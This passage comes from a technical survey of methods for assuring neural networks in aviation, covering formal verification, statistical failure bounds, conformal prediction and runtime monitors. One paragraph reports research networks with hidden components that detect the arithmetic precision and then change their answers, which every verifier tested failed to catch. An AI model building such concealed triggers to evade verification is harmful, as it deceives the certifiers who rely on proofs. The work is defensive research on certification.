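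2. Note the lowest and highest true offset and angle in each tile.
3. Calculate the darkest and brightest value that each pixel can take when the camera is anywhere in the tile. These ranges form a box that contains every possible image from the tile.
4. Use a verifier to find the lowest and highest output of the network for any image in the box.
5. Compare the outputs with the true values.

If the true offset in tile $i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, and the network's output lies between $l'_i$ and $u'_i$, the error can be no larger than

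$$e_i = \max(u'_i - l_i,\; u_i - l'_i)$$

For example, suppose the true offset in a tile is between 10.0 and 10.1 units, where one unit is about five centimetres, and the network's output is between 9.6 and 10.9. The largest possible error is then the greater of 10.9 − 10.0 and 10.1 − 9.6, which is 0.9 units.

Yang and Rinard used 960,000 tiles, each 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees, and solved four optimisation problems per tile. Solving them took about 15 hours on 40 processors. They proved that the offset error never exceeds 12.66 units (about 63 centimetres) and that the angle error never exceeds 7.13 degrees. For 99% of camera positions, the offset error is below 2.65 units (about 13 centimetres).

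The bounds are reasonably tight. The team found an actual offset error of 9.12 units by trying individual images, so the true maximum lies between 9.12 and 12.66. Some looseness is unavoidable because even a perfect network would get an error bound equal to the width of a tile. Smaller tiles give tighter bounds but usually take longer, though very large tiles are also slow because they leave more neurons undecided.

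In service, a monitor can also compare each new image with Tiler's stored boxes. An image outside all of them cannot have come from the modelled scene, so the monitor should raise an alarm. If a genuine image of the scene lies in one or more boxes, the largest error bound among those boxes applies to it. But the monitor cannot determine whether an image inside a box is genuine, and Yang and Rinard know of no practical way to do so. A simple search would also be slow. It could require nearly a billion range checks per image, although a box can be ruled out as soon as one pixel falls outside its range.

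The main obstacle is the scene model, whose artificial road has no shadows, worn paint, rain or other vehicles. A shadow like those suspected of disrupting TaxiNet could put the image outside every box, and the monitor would then sound an alarm in ordinary sunny weather. An engineer could add the sun's position to the model, but each new quantity multiplies the number of tiles. With 100 possible positions of the sun, the 15-hour calculation would take about two months, even if each tile took no longer to solve.

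### Verified regions as runtime guards

Without a scene model, engineers can start from data with known labels. Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, guidance published by the University of York, describe local robustness. A network $f$ is locally robust around an input $x$ if

$$\|x' - x\| < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x)$$

In words, every input $x'$ within distance $\delta$ of $x$ gets the same label as $x$. A verifier can search for the largest $\delta$ for which this holds. If the network labels $x$ correctly and the correct label is the same for every input within that distance, the network is correct on all of them.

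Regions around single inputs are small, so a method called DeepSafe looks for larger ones by grouping similar data points that share a label. A verifier such as Marabou then finds the radius around each group's centre within which the network's label stays the same. Engineers can store these "safe regions" on board as runtime guards. A safety controller would accept an output if the input lay in one of the regions, and treat it with more caution otherwise.

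Engineers can also limit the proof to the most dangerous mistakes. Grese and Pasareanu describe a network that predicts whether a driver will react slowly, at medium speed or fast. A verifier might be unable to prove that the label stays "fast" throughout a region, but still prove that it never becomes "slow". The regions where the label never becomes "slow" may be larger than those where it never changes.

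Grese and Pasareanu suggest this kind of guard but report no trial of it. Its value would depend on what share of the inputs that occur in service fall inside the safe regions. If 30% did, the guard would raise an alarm on the other 70%, even if the network were right on nearly all of them. The proof also shows only that the label stays the same within a region, so a wrong label at the centre would make the whole region wrong. Someone still has to establish that similar inputs should have the same label.

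### Real images have no written specification

For a camera network, that last step is the hardest. Engineers usually prove local robustness around hand-labelled photographs. This is useful against sensor noise, which changes each pixel slightly, but of little use against changes in weather or light. A shadow that halves the brightness of a white line can change its pixels by more than 100 of the 255 brightness levels, whereas proofs in the competition typically allow changes of 1 to 15.

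Some researchers replace the exact scene model with a generator, a network trained to produce realistic pictures. One group of problems in the competition uses a generator for an aircraft taxiing task. The generator takes four inputs (the aircraft's offset, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings) and produces a picture, which goes straight to the steering network. The verifier treats the two networks as one, so it only has to consider those four inputs instead of thousands of pixels.

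The proof then covers every picture that the generator can produce within the chosen limits. Those pictures may not include everything the camera will see on a real taxiway, and checking whether they do requires real images. If the generator's training data included no pictures of an intersection with missing markings, the generator would be unlikely to produce one, so the proof would probably not cover the place where TaxiNet veered off.

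### Proofs about ideal arithmetic

Even a correct proof may not apply to the network in the aircraft, because most verifiers prove properties of a network that uses exact arithmetic, while real computers round their results. The rounded result can depend on the precision and the order of operations. In single precision, a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Subtracting first gives 1.

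A neural network adds thousands of numbers in every layer. Graphics processors do many of these additions in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs. Because the order affects rounding, the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same image. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for a network computed with exact arithmetic but unsound for the network as deployed. More precise arithmetic in the verifier does not help unless the aircraft's computer also uses it.

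To show that the difference matters, the team built networks with hidden components that detect the precision or order of the calculation. Such a network behaves well in exact arithmetic but changes its answers on a particular kind of computer. Every verifier they tested failed to detect this. Because these networks were built as attacks, the result is little help in estimating how often an untampered network would fail. Rounding differences in an untampered network are usually tiny and matter mainly where a property holds by a very small margin. A manufacturer that buys a network from an outside supplier has more reason to worry, because a proof about the network in exact arithmetic would not reveal such a component.

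The competition organisers met the same problem when they checked counterexamples. Two programs may give different answers about whether an output near a limit breaks the rule. The organisers now run every counterexample with the same software version. They also accept those that come within 0.0001 of breaking the output limit, but these cannot overturn another tool's proof. They acknowledge that this makes their results repeatable but does not settle which answer is right on other computers.

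Szász and colleagues expect proofs about deployed networks to require much more computation. Interval propagation can give valid bounds for the deployed network if engineers know which orders of addition produce the lowest and highest results. Fixed-point arithmetic, which uses a set number of digits after the decimal point, is another option because its rounding error has a known limit. An avionics supplier may have an easier task than most because it can choose a processor and software that always perform the additions in the same order.

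An exhaustive check like the one for HCAS and VCAS can avoid the problem because it compares a real computer's outputs with the table. But the result applies only to computers that calculate in the same way. The DLR team used a workstation, so a manufacturer would have to repeat the check on the aircraft's own computer, running the flight software.

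## Statistical guarantees from samples

When engineers cannot check every input, they can test a random sample and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. This is weaker than a proof because the system may fail on untested inputs and the bound has a small chance of being wrong. But the method works for networks of any size, and engineers need to know the correct outputs only for the sampled inputs, so they don't need a formula that defines the correct output for every possible photograph.

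### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each test and the tests are independent. It passes one test with probability $1-p$ and all $n$ tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. An engineer who sees no failures can reject any value of $p$ that would have made this result very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means a probability of at most $\delta$, the condition is $(1-p)^n \leq \delta$. Taking logarithms gives

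$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}$$

because $-\ln(1-p)$ is almost equal to $p$ when $p$ is small. The engineer then has confidence $1-\delta$ that the failure probability is below $p$.

For $p = 0.001$ and 95% confidence, $\ln 20$ is about 3, so the engineer needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the total rises to about 4,740. The 95% describes the method, in the sense that a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass all 3,000 tests only about one time in 20.

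The same formula works for hours of operation. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion flight hours, the engineer needs about three billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years. The table applies the formula to aviation's limits for large aeroplanes, assuming a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Level | Maximum rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time for the fleet |
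|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 10,000 years |
| B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 100 years |
| C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 year |
| D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 days |

### Why testing alone cannot reach the highest levels

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that testing could not measure the reliability of life-critical software because the tests would take far too long. That year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics. If an engineer starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible and then sees $t$ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another $s$ hours is $t/(t+s)$. A system that has run for 10,000 hours without failure therefore has only an even chance of surviving another 10,000.

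Faster simulation does not solve the problem, because the bound would apply only to failures in the simulator. A thousand computers, each running 1,000 times faster than real time, could simulate three billion hours in about four months, but the simulator may not include the shadow or worn marking that causes a failure on a real runway.

Prior evidence can greatly reduce the number of failure-free hours needed. Suppose analysis makes an engineer 99% sure that a program has no fault that could cause the failure. Even on the worst assumption about the failure rate if there is such a fault, about 3.7 million failure-free hours bring the expected failure rate down to one in a billion hours. An engineer with no prior evidence would need about a billion hours. The reduction is large because a very faulty program would probably have failed early, and a slightly faulty one adds little risk.

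This argument may suit a short program that compares two numbers, but it does not suit a camera network. The network's developers already know that it misreads some images, so nobody can be 99% sure that it has no faults.

Another reply is to use redundant channels. If two channels each fail once in 30,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers could check each channel's failure rate with 90,000 hours of testing. Butler and Finelli objected that independence would itself need evidence, and an earlier experiment gave reason to doubt it. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that 27 separately written versions of one program failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. If only 1% of one channel's failures coincided with failures of the other, the pair would fail about once in three million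 hours, which is over 300 times the once-in-a-billion-hours rate.

The same difficulty applies to testing a monitor. Suppose a network makes one dangerous error every 1,000 hours and the monitor may miss only one error in a million. To confirm that miss rate, engineers need the monitor to catch about three million independent errors without missing any. The network would take three billion hours in service to make that many, so engineers would have to provoke them artificially.

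The most practical response is to use networks only where the reliability requirement is less strict. EASA's initial limit of DAL C keeps the required testing small enough for a trial fleet to complete. But if the network is retrained, the test hours must be accumulated again unless the manufacturer can show that the earlier hours are still relevant.

### Why generalisation bounds are loose

The generalisation bound that EASA asks for under LM-04 has to overcome a problem that the zero-failure bound avoids. Training chooses the network because it does well on the training images, so some of its success there may be luck. A simple bound allows for this by counting every network that training could have chosen. If there are $N$ of them and $n$ training images, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the gap between the error on the training data and the expected error is at most

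$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A network with two million parameters of 32 bits each could take $2^{64{,}000{,}000}$ forms, so $\ln N$ is about 44 million. With 100,000 training images, the bound limits the gap to 1,490 percentage points. This limit is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The developer would need about 890 billion images to reduce it to half a percentage point.

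More refined bounds are based on how far a network can be compressed, or how easily networks of its type fit random labels. These bounds are much smaller, but for large networks they are often still too large to support a safety claim.

An independent test set avoids most of this. The network is fixed before anyone looks at the test images, so $N = 1$, and about 106,000 images are enough for the same margin of half a percentage point at 99% confidence. If the developers use the results to choose between versions of the network, they have to count those versions in $N$.

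### Split conformal prediction

All these bounds concern average error rates. Conformal prediction instead gives each output a range that should contain the true value at a chosen rate. In the split version, engineers keep some labelled images out of training and use them only for calibration. For a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline, the steps are:

1. Run the frozen network on the calibration images, here nine of them, and record the size of each error.
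2. Sort the errors: 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 and 1.50 metres.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, here 20%.
4. Calculate $k = (n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounding up if necessary. Here $k = 10 \times 0.8 = 8$, and the eighth error is 0.60 metres.
5. In service, add and subtract that error. If the network outputs 0.4 metres to the right, the interval runs from 0.2 metres left to 1.0 metre right.

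The method works because a new image gives a tenth error, which is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. The new error therefore has at least an 80% chance of being no larger than the eighth-smallest calibration error. The network can be any size, and its errors need not follow any particular distribution.

The exact guarantee is

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \geq 1-\alpha$$

where $X_{n+1}$ is the new image, $Y_{n+1}$ the true value and $C(X_{n+1})$ the interval. It holds if the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Independent images from a single source meet this condition.

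The probability is an average over possible calibration sets and new images. With nine calibration images, an unlucky set could give intervals that contain the truth far less than 80% of the time. With 1,000 images and a 90% target, the actual rate would usually lie between 88% and 92%.

The guarantee also does not apply to any particular input. Suppose that 95% of images are bright, and that the intervals contain the true value for 94% of the bright images but only 14% of the dim ones. The overall rate is still the guaranteed 90%, even though the intervals are nearly useless for dim images. Engineers can calibrate separately for dim images, but only if they anticipated that condition and have enough examples of it.

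Conformal prediction also does not make very low failure rates easier to demonstrate. Nine images are too few to support a 5% miss rate, because $k$ would be ten and there are only nine calibration errors. A 5% rate requires at least 19 images, and a rate of one in a billion requires about a billion.

### Traffic signs and a robot

For classification, the method gives a set of possible labels instead of an interval. *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes an early test for runtime monitoring with two networks. One sorts traffic signs into 43 types, and the other chooses among four movements for a robot following a wall.

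In one version, the monitor finds the 15 training examples whose values in a late layer of the network are most similar to those of the new input. For each possible label, it counts how many of the 15 have a different label. It keeps the label if enough of the calibration examples had a count at least as high. If only one label remains, the monitor accepts the output. If several remain, it raises an alarm, and if none remain, the input may be unfamiliar.

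| Task | Accuracy of the network | Chosen error rate | Measured error rate | Inputs with several labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 96.5% | 1% | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Traffic signs | 96.5% | 2% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Robot | 86.8% | 1% | 0.9% | 63% |
| Robot | 86.8% | 2% | 1.3% | 51.4% |

The measured error rates were close to the chosen ones in both tasks, but the robot's monitor would request help more than half the time. A weaker network needs larger sets to reach the same error rate. Set size also depends on how the method compares examples. When the team compared raw traffic-sign images instead of the network's internal values, every input had several possible labels at the 1% setting.

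The 1% is a share of all inputs, including those that raise an alarm. The robot's monitor gave several labels to 63% of inputs. If all the errors fell among the other 37%, the error rate there would be about 2.4%.

The traffic-sign result may be somewhat optimistic. That dataset contains about 30 video images of each physical sign, and Boursinos and Koutsoukos do not say whether they kept images of the same sign together when they split the data. If they separated them, the training and calibration sets contained near-copies of the test images.

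### Conformal boxes around a runway

In vision-based landing, one network usually draws a box around the runway in the camera image, and the system crops the image to that box. Another network then locates the runway's corners, and the system uses them to calculate the aircraft's position. These later steps may fail if the box cuts off part of the runway, so the box needs to contain the whole runway, not just overlap it well.

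Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) tested two runway detectors in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*. The detectors scored about 97% and 98% on a standard measure of precision based on overlap, but the scores fell to about 1% when the predicted box also had to contain the whole runway.

The team used conformal prediction to enlarge the boxes, calculating a separate margin for each side from the calibration errors. To contain the runway at least 70% of the time, they divided the permitted 30% miss rate by four, so each side could be wrong 7.5% of the time. This Bonferroni correction is valid however the four errors are related, but it usually makes the box larger than necessary. The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 74% to 77% of cases, with average margins of 7 to 12 pixels. The stricter score rose from about 1% to between 53%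 and 57%.

This is a clear improvement, but a 70% target still lets the system cut off part of the runway in three images out of ten. Stricter targets need larger margins and more data. With 2,000 calibration boxes, the method could support a miss rate no lower than 0.2% for all four sides together. The guarantee also covers only boxes that the team could match to a runway, so it does not apply when the detector finds nothing.

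The average can hide a weakness at close range. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) defines a similar landing task at distances from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles. A runway looks almost 40 times narrower at the far end of that range than at the near end. A fixed margin of ten pixels could be larger than needed at the far end and too small just before landing, while the overall rate stayed on target.

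### Error bounds in the manner of satellite navigation

An aircraft's navigation system usually combines several sources and gives more weight to the more certain ones. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) therefore treats well-calibrated uncertainty as a basic requirement for vision-based position estimates. If the network is overconfident, the navigation system will give too much weight to a bad position.

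Satellite navigation receivers have a method for catching such errors. A receiver needs four satellites to calculate a position, and with more than four it can check whether the signals agree. This is receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted it to runway images. They trained a network to estimate the position of each runway corner in the image along with its own uncertainty. Because the network can be confidently wrong on unfamiliar images, they added a consistency check:

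1. Find the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the estimated corners, giving less weight to uncertain corners.
2. Calculate where the corners should appear in an image taken from there.
3. Divide each difference between the estimated and calculated corners by its stated uncertainty, then square and add the results.
4. Reject the image if the total is too high.

Four corners give eight measurements, one horizontal and one vertical for each. Position and orientation have six unknowns, so only two measurements are left for checking. If all errors are Gaussian noise, the sum of squared normalized residuals exceeds 23 in about one image in 100,000.

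Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculated how large the error could be in an image that passes this check. Their bound, the protection level, is

$$PL = g_{max}\,\lambda + k\,\sigma$$

The term $k\sigma$ covers ordinary noise, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the position error and $k$ is a safety factor, about 4.6 in the paper's example. The other term covers a serious error in one corner. Here $\lambda$ is the largest disagreement such an error can cause while the probability that the check misses it is still above the allowed limit, and $g_{max}$ converts this disagreement into metres of position error for the worst corner and direction. If the protection level exceeds a fixed alert limit, the aircraft must stop relying on the camera and use another instrument.

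The team calculated the protection levels for a simulated runway 3 kilometres long and 50 metres wide, with one pixel of noise. At a distance of 2 kilometres, the bound along the approach path was over 700 metres, and the bounds on sideways position and height were between 24 and 52 metres. The runway's edge is 25 metres from its centreline, so a sideways bound of 24 metres is barely small enough to tell the two apart.

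An independent source for the aircraft's orientation reduced the bounds at 2 kilometres to under 140 metres along the path, about 2.5 metres sideways and about 6 metres in height. Using more points on the runway also helped, reducing the bound along the path at 1 kilometre from over 400 metres with four points to below 26 metres with 30. An aircraft maker would therefore get much tighter bounds by adding markings or an inertial sensor than by using the four corners alone.

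The calculation depends on a fault rate that nobody has measured. Bruvik and colleagues assume that the network badly misplaces each corner in one image out of 10,000, independently of the others. They allow a total risk of one in 100,000 that the error exceeds the bound without an alarm. If the real fault rate were one in 1,000, two corners would be wrong in about six images per million. The four-corner check cannot protect against these double faults, which alone would use up 60% of the permitted risk.

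It is also doubtful that faults in different corners are independent. The team gives a misidentified runway edge as one example of a fault, and that would probably misplace the corners at both ends of the edge. At the original fault rate, if one faulty image in ten involved two corners, the risk from double faults would be four times the total allowed.

The risk limit also has no unit of time. If it applies to each image and the camera takes ten images a second, a one-minute approach has 600 chances of an undetected error. The risk for the whole approach could be anywhere from one in 100,000 to 0.6%, depending on how closely errors in successive images are related.

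A more basic limit of consistency checks is that they can miss errors that agree with one another. If the network mistakes a parallel taxiway for the runway and marks four plausible corners on it, the corners may fit a real aircraft position almost perfectly. The check would then pass the image, and the aircraft would line up with the taxiway. RAIM excludes such cases by assuming that only a few measurements are faulty at once. That assumption is easier to defend for separate satellites than for four outputs of one network.

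### DEM

The method in Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *DEM*, checks whether a network gives the same answer for slightly altered versions of an input. DEM stands for "DNN Enable Monitor", where a DNN is a deep neural network. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on the input and note the label.
2. Create 1,000 altered copies by making small random changes to the pixels.
3. Run the network on the copies and count how many get the same label.
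4. Accept the output if the count exceeds a threshold, and otherwise send it to a person.

The engineers choose the size of the changes and the threshold separately for each label, using correctly classified images and adversarial inputs. An adversarial input is an image that someone has altered slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. Such an input often lies in a small region where the network gives wrong answers, so slightly changed copies of it tend to get different labels.

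The team tested DEM on two networks that sort small photographs into ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. DEM flagged between 86% and 99% of the adversarial inputs, depending on the category and network, while an older detector flagged 30% to 57%. But DEM accepted between 50% and 99% of the unaltered images, and for cats it flagged about half of the correct outputs.

This would be a heavy burden in service, where adversarial inputs should be rare. If one cat image in 1,000 were adversarial, and the detector flagged 91% of adversarial images and accepted 51% of genuine ones, as it did for cats, only about one alarm in 540 would be for an adversarial image. Katz and colleagues concede that their results as a whole do not meet aerospace certification standards.

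The test also left out the errors that matter most in ordinary operation, which are mistakes on unaltered images. The two networks misclassified about 12% and 16% of the unaltered test images, and the team removed all of these before testing DEM. The results therefore measure only how well DEM detects deliberate attacks.

Agreement among slightly altered copies of an input is weak evidence that the label is correct. If all 1,000 copies get the same label, the zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of such copies would get a different one. The network's answer is stable in that small region but may still be wrong. Daedalean's network mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter because the shapes were similar. Slight changes to the pixels would leave the shape intact, so DEM could well accept that output.

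### Bounding the Black Box

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate for the whole network based on similar sampling. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and describe the disturbances the network must tolerate, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer would then measure the failure probability without needing access to the network's weights. This division of work is sensible because how much risk to accept is a public decision that developers should not make for themselves.

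The measurement uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA creates random variations of one image and, for each variation, records the network's highest confidence in any wrong label. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, transforming them if necessary, and uses the fitted curve to calculate how often the score would exceed a set threshold. gRoMA repeats this for many images in a category, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

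The fitted curve lets RoMA estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in the sample, but this extrapolation is also its main weakness. Under a normal distribution, a score six standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in a billion draws, and a sample of 1,000 scores typically reaches little more than three standard deviations. The normality test therefore checks the middle of the curve but not the unobserved tail on which the safety claim depends.

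Levy and Perl cite tests in which RoMA's estimates differed by less than one percentage point from exact values for small collision-avoidance networks. That accuracy is good for a failure probability of 5%, but one percentage point is ten million times the paper's target of one in a billion.

Another problem is the margin for sampling error, which gRoMA calculates from Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality requires few assumptions but gives a very conservative margin. To bring the margin alone down to one in a billion with 99% confidence, the developer would need about 2.3 billion billion images. At a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. The zero-failure bound would require far fewer images, but still 4.6 billion independent tests on labelled photographs.

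Like DEM's evaluation, gRoMA starts from images that the network classifies correctly, so a network that missed 2% of pedestrians in clear conditions could still receive a good score if its correct detections were stable. The paper also sets its target per hour of operation but measures probabilities per altered image, and it doesn't convert between the two.

The paper uses an automatic braking system for cars as its example. It describes how an authority and a developer would apply the method, but it gives no measured failure rate and leaves a full test on a real system to future work, so it provides no evidence that a braking network could pass.

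*Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020) presents a sampling method that does not rely on a normal distribution. The method draws random inputs, runs the network on them and looks for a compact region that contains all the resulting outputs. With enough samples, it gives high confidence that a new output will fall in this region with at least a chosen probability. If the whole region is safe, the network's output is safe with at least that probability. The method works for any network, but it needs independent samples from a known or well-modelled distribution of inputs. Engineers can often model sensor noise this way, but they can hardly model everything that might appear in front of a runway camera.

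### Changing conditions and correlated images

All these methods use past or simulated data to support a claim about future inputs. Changing conditions and runs of similar images affect each method differently.

| Method | If conditions change | If images come in runs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure bound | It applies only to the tested conditions | Many images may count as only a few tests |
| Generalisation bound | The error in service can exceed the bound | The number of training images overstates the evidence |
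| Conformal prediction | Intervals may miss the truth too often | Misses may cluster in a few flights |
| Protection levels | Stated uncertainties and fault rates may be wrong | One fault can last for a whole approach |
| DEM | The network may be stably wrong on new scenes | Repeated agreement adds little evidence |
| Bounding the Black Box | The certified rate no longer holds | The sampling margin is too small |

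Correlation between test images can greatly weaken the guarantee. Suppose an engineer tests 3,000 images without a failure, but they come from ten flights of 300 images each. If the network fails either on every image from a flight or on none, the engineer has only ten independent tests, and the 95% upper bound on the failure probability rises from 0.1% to 26%.

Engineers using conformal prediction can avoid this by treating each flight as one example. They take the largest error from each calibration flight and sort these errors. With 99 flights and a 10% allowed miss rate, they use the 90th smallest. The resulting interval contains the truth throughout a new flight with at least 90% probability, provided that the flights are exchangeable. The interval will usually be wider, and this example requires 99 calibration flights, but the guarantee is much closer to what a pilot needs.

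Changed conditions are harder to correct for because the engineer may not know about them. If a tenth of the images in service show a situation absent from the calibration data, and the intervals always fail on those images, coverage falls from 90% to 81%. Levy and Perl accept that a material change invalidates their certificate, and suggest a runtime monitor that switches to a safe manoeuvre outside the certified conditions. The certificate then depends on how well the monitor detects unfamiliar inputs.

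If true answers arrive during operation, engineers can adjust the intervals as they go. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published a simple rule for this in 2021:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\alpha_t$ is the rate used to build the current interval, $e_t$ is 1 if that interval missed the truth and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 10% and $\gamma = 0.01$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.9 percentage points, which widens the next interval, and each success raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.1 points. After 10,000 outputs, the measured miss rate must lie between about 9.1% and 10.9%, regardless of the order of the images or how conditions change.

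This rule recovers the long-run average without exchangeable data, but it gives no guarantee for the next output. Starting from 10%, the system could miss 12 times in a row before the rule made the interval unlimited, at which point a fallback should take over. The rule can also reach its average by mixing intervals that are too narrow with ones that are too wide to be useful.

It also needs the true answer after each output, and in a fleet these answers often arrive late or not at all. After touchdown, a landing system might compare its estimates with an accurate record of the flight path. The airline could then widen the intervals for the next flight, but not for the approach on which the errors occurred.

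## Controlled experiments on runtime monitors

A runtime monitor has no ground truth in service, so researchers test it on labelled images or in a simulator, where they know the correct outputs. They run the monitor together with the network and count how many wrong outputs it lets through and how many correct ones it rejects.

### Misses and false alarms

Suppose a network produces 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Its monitor raises an alarm on 90% of the wrong outputs and on 2% of the correct ones.

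| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct outputs | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

The error rate among the outputs the system uses falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,800. But only 90 of the 2,088 alarms, or about one in 23, are genuine. At ten images a second, producing the 100,000 outputs takes less than three hours, and a false alarm occurs every five seconds on average, which is too often for any pilot to tolerate.

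The monitor has a recall of 90% (the share of errors that raise an alarm) and a precision of 4.3% (the share of alarms that are genuine). Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. If 10,000 of the outputs were wrong, the same monitor would have a precision of 83%. Researchers often test monitors on difficult images with many errors, so a published precision may be far higher than an airline would see.

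These counts also treat every error as equally dangerous and every false alarm as harmless. Guerin, Sena Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose measures that allow for the consequences. Each output gets a safety score $S$ and a mission score $M$, which estimate how safe the system will be afterwards and how much of its task it will complete. For $n$ test inputs, the measures are

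$$SG = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(S_{f,m}(x_i) - S_f(x_i)\big)$$

$$RH = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(S_{f^*}(x_i) - S_{f,m}(x_i)\big)$$

$$AC = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(M_f(x_i) - M_{f,m}(x_i)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the network alone, $f,m$ is the network with its monitor, and $f^*$ is a perfect network. Safety gain ($SG$) is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard ($RH$) is the hazard that remains, and availability cost ($AC$) is how much of the mission is lost because of the monitor.

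In the simplest scoring, an undetected error has a safety score of 0, a rejected correct output has a mission score of 0, and everything else scores 1. The monitor in the example then has a safety gain of 0.0009, a residual hazard of 0.0001 and an availability cost of about 0.02. The safety gain and residual hazard add up to 0.001, the network's original error rate.

More realistic scoring can change how effective a monitor appears. Guerin and colleagues tested a drone that has lost its position and must land in a city. A network labels each pixel of a camera image with a class such as road, building or tree, and the system proposes circular landing sites. The monitor re-examines each site at full resolution and rejects any that contains road or building. On 420 images, the monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195 when the team scored its verdicts on the proposed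 sites. When they scored the place where the drone would land, the safety gain was only 0.108 and the residual hazard was 0.212.

The difference comes from false alarms. If the monitor rejects the only safe site, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. A certifier therefore needs to know what the fallback does before judging a false-alarm rate.

### Activation patterns

The activation-pattern monitor of Cheng and colleagues records each neuron as on (1) if its value is above zero and off (0) otherwise. It raises an alarm if a new image's pattern is missing from the set stored for the predicted class. That set contains the patterns seen in training and all patterns within a chosen Hamming distance of them. Hamming distance is the number of positions in which two patterns differ, so at a distance of one, the training pattern 001 also adds 101, 011 and 000 to the set.

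A layer of 40 neurons has about a trillion possible patterns. The team stored the permitted ones in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of yes-or-no questions, so that a lookup takes at most about one step per neuron. These diagrams become impractical above roughly 200 neurons, so for larger layers engineers can limit monitoring to the neurons that most affect the output.

The team tested the monitor on a network that reads handwritten digits and misclassifies 1.19% of the validation images. The last column below follows from that error rate and the other two columns.

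| Permitted distance | Images that raise an alarm | Alarms that are genuine | Errors that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.7% | 16% |

At a distance of two, the monitor misses 84% of the errors. Cheng and colleagues present this as a good setting because the monitor raises no alarm on 99.4% of images. At a distance of zero, it misses only 31% of the errors but rejects about 7% of the correct outputs. The team recommends increasing the distance until an alarm probably indicates an error. This favours precision and may leave a safety-critical system with too little protection.

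False alarms became a problem when the method was used outside the standard datasets. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes trials on a laboratory race track, where small changes in daylight could trigger them. Cheng replaced each stored pattern with one that allows for such changes. For every training image, interval propagation gives the range of values that each monitored neuron can take if the input changes by up to a chosen amount $\Delta$. Suppose the ranges for three neurons are 0.2 to 0.9, −0.8 to −0.1, and −0.1 to 0.3. The first neuron is always on, the second is always off and the third could be either, so the monitor stores both 100 and 101.

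If every value of a new input lies within $\Delta$ of the corresponding value for some training image, the monitor is guaranteed not to raise an alarm. Engineers can apply this limit to the pixels or to the values in an earlier layer.

On the track, false alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125% of images. At ten images a second, that would be one false alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 16. Cheng reports that the monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track at roughly the same rate as before, but he gives no figure for that rate and calls the evaluation preliminary. Some of his other monitors had no false alarms but hardly ever raised an alarm. The guarantee rules out certain false alarms but does not limit missed errors.

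### Boxes

An on-off pattern records whether a neuron is active but not how strongly. A box monitor instead stores the lowest and highest values of each neuron over the training images in a class, and raises an alarm if any neuron's value falls outside its range. Thomas Henzinger, Anna Lukina and Christian Schilling introduced a monitor of this kind, Outside-the-Box, in 2020.

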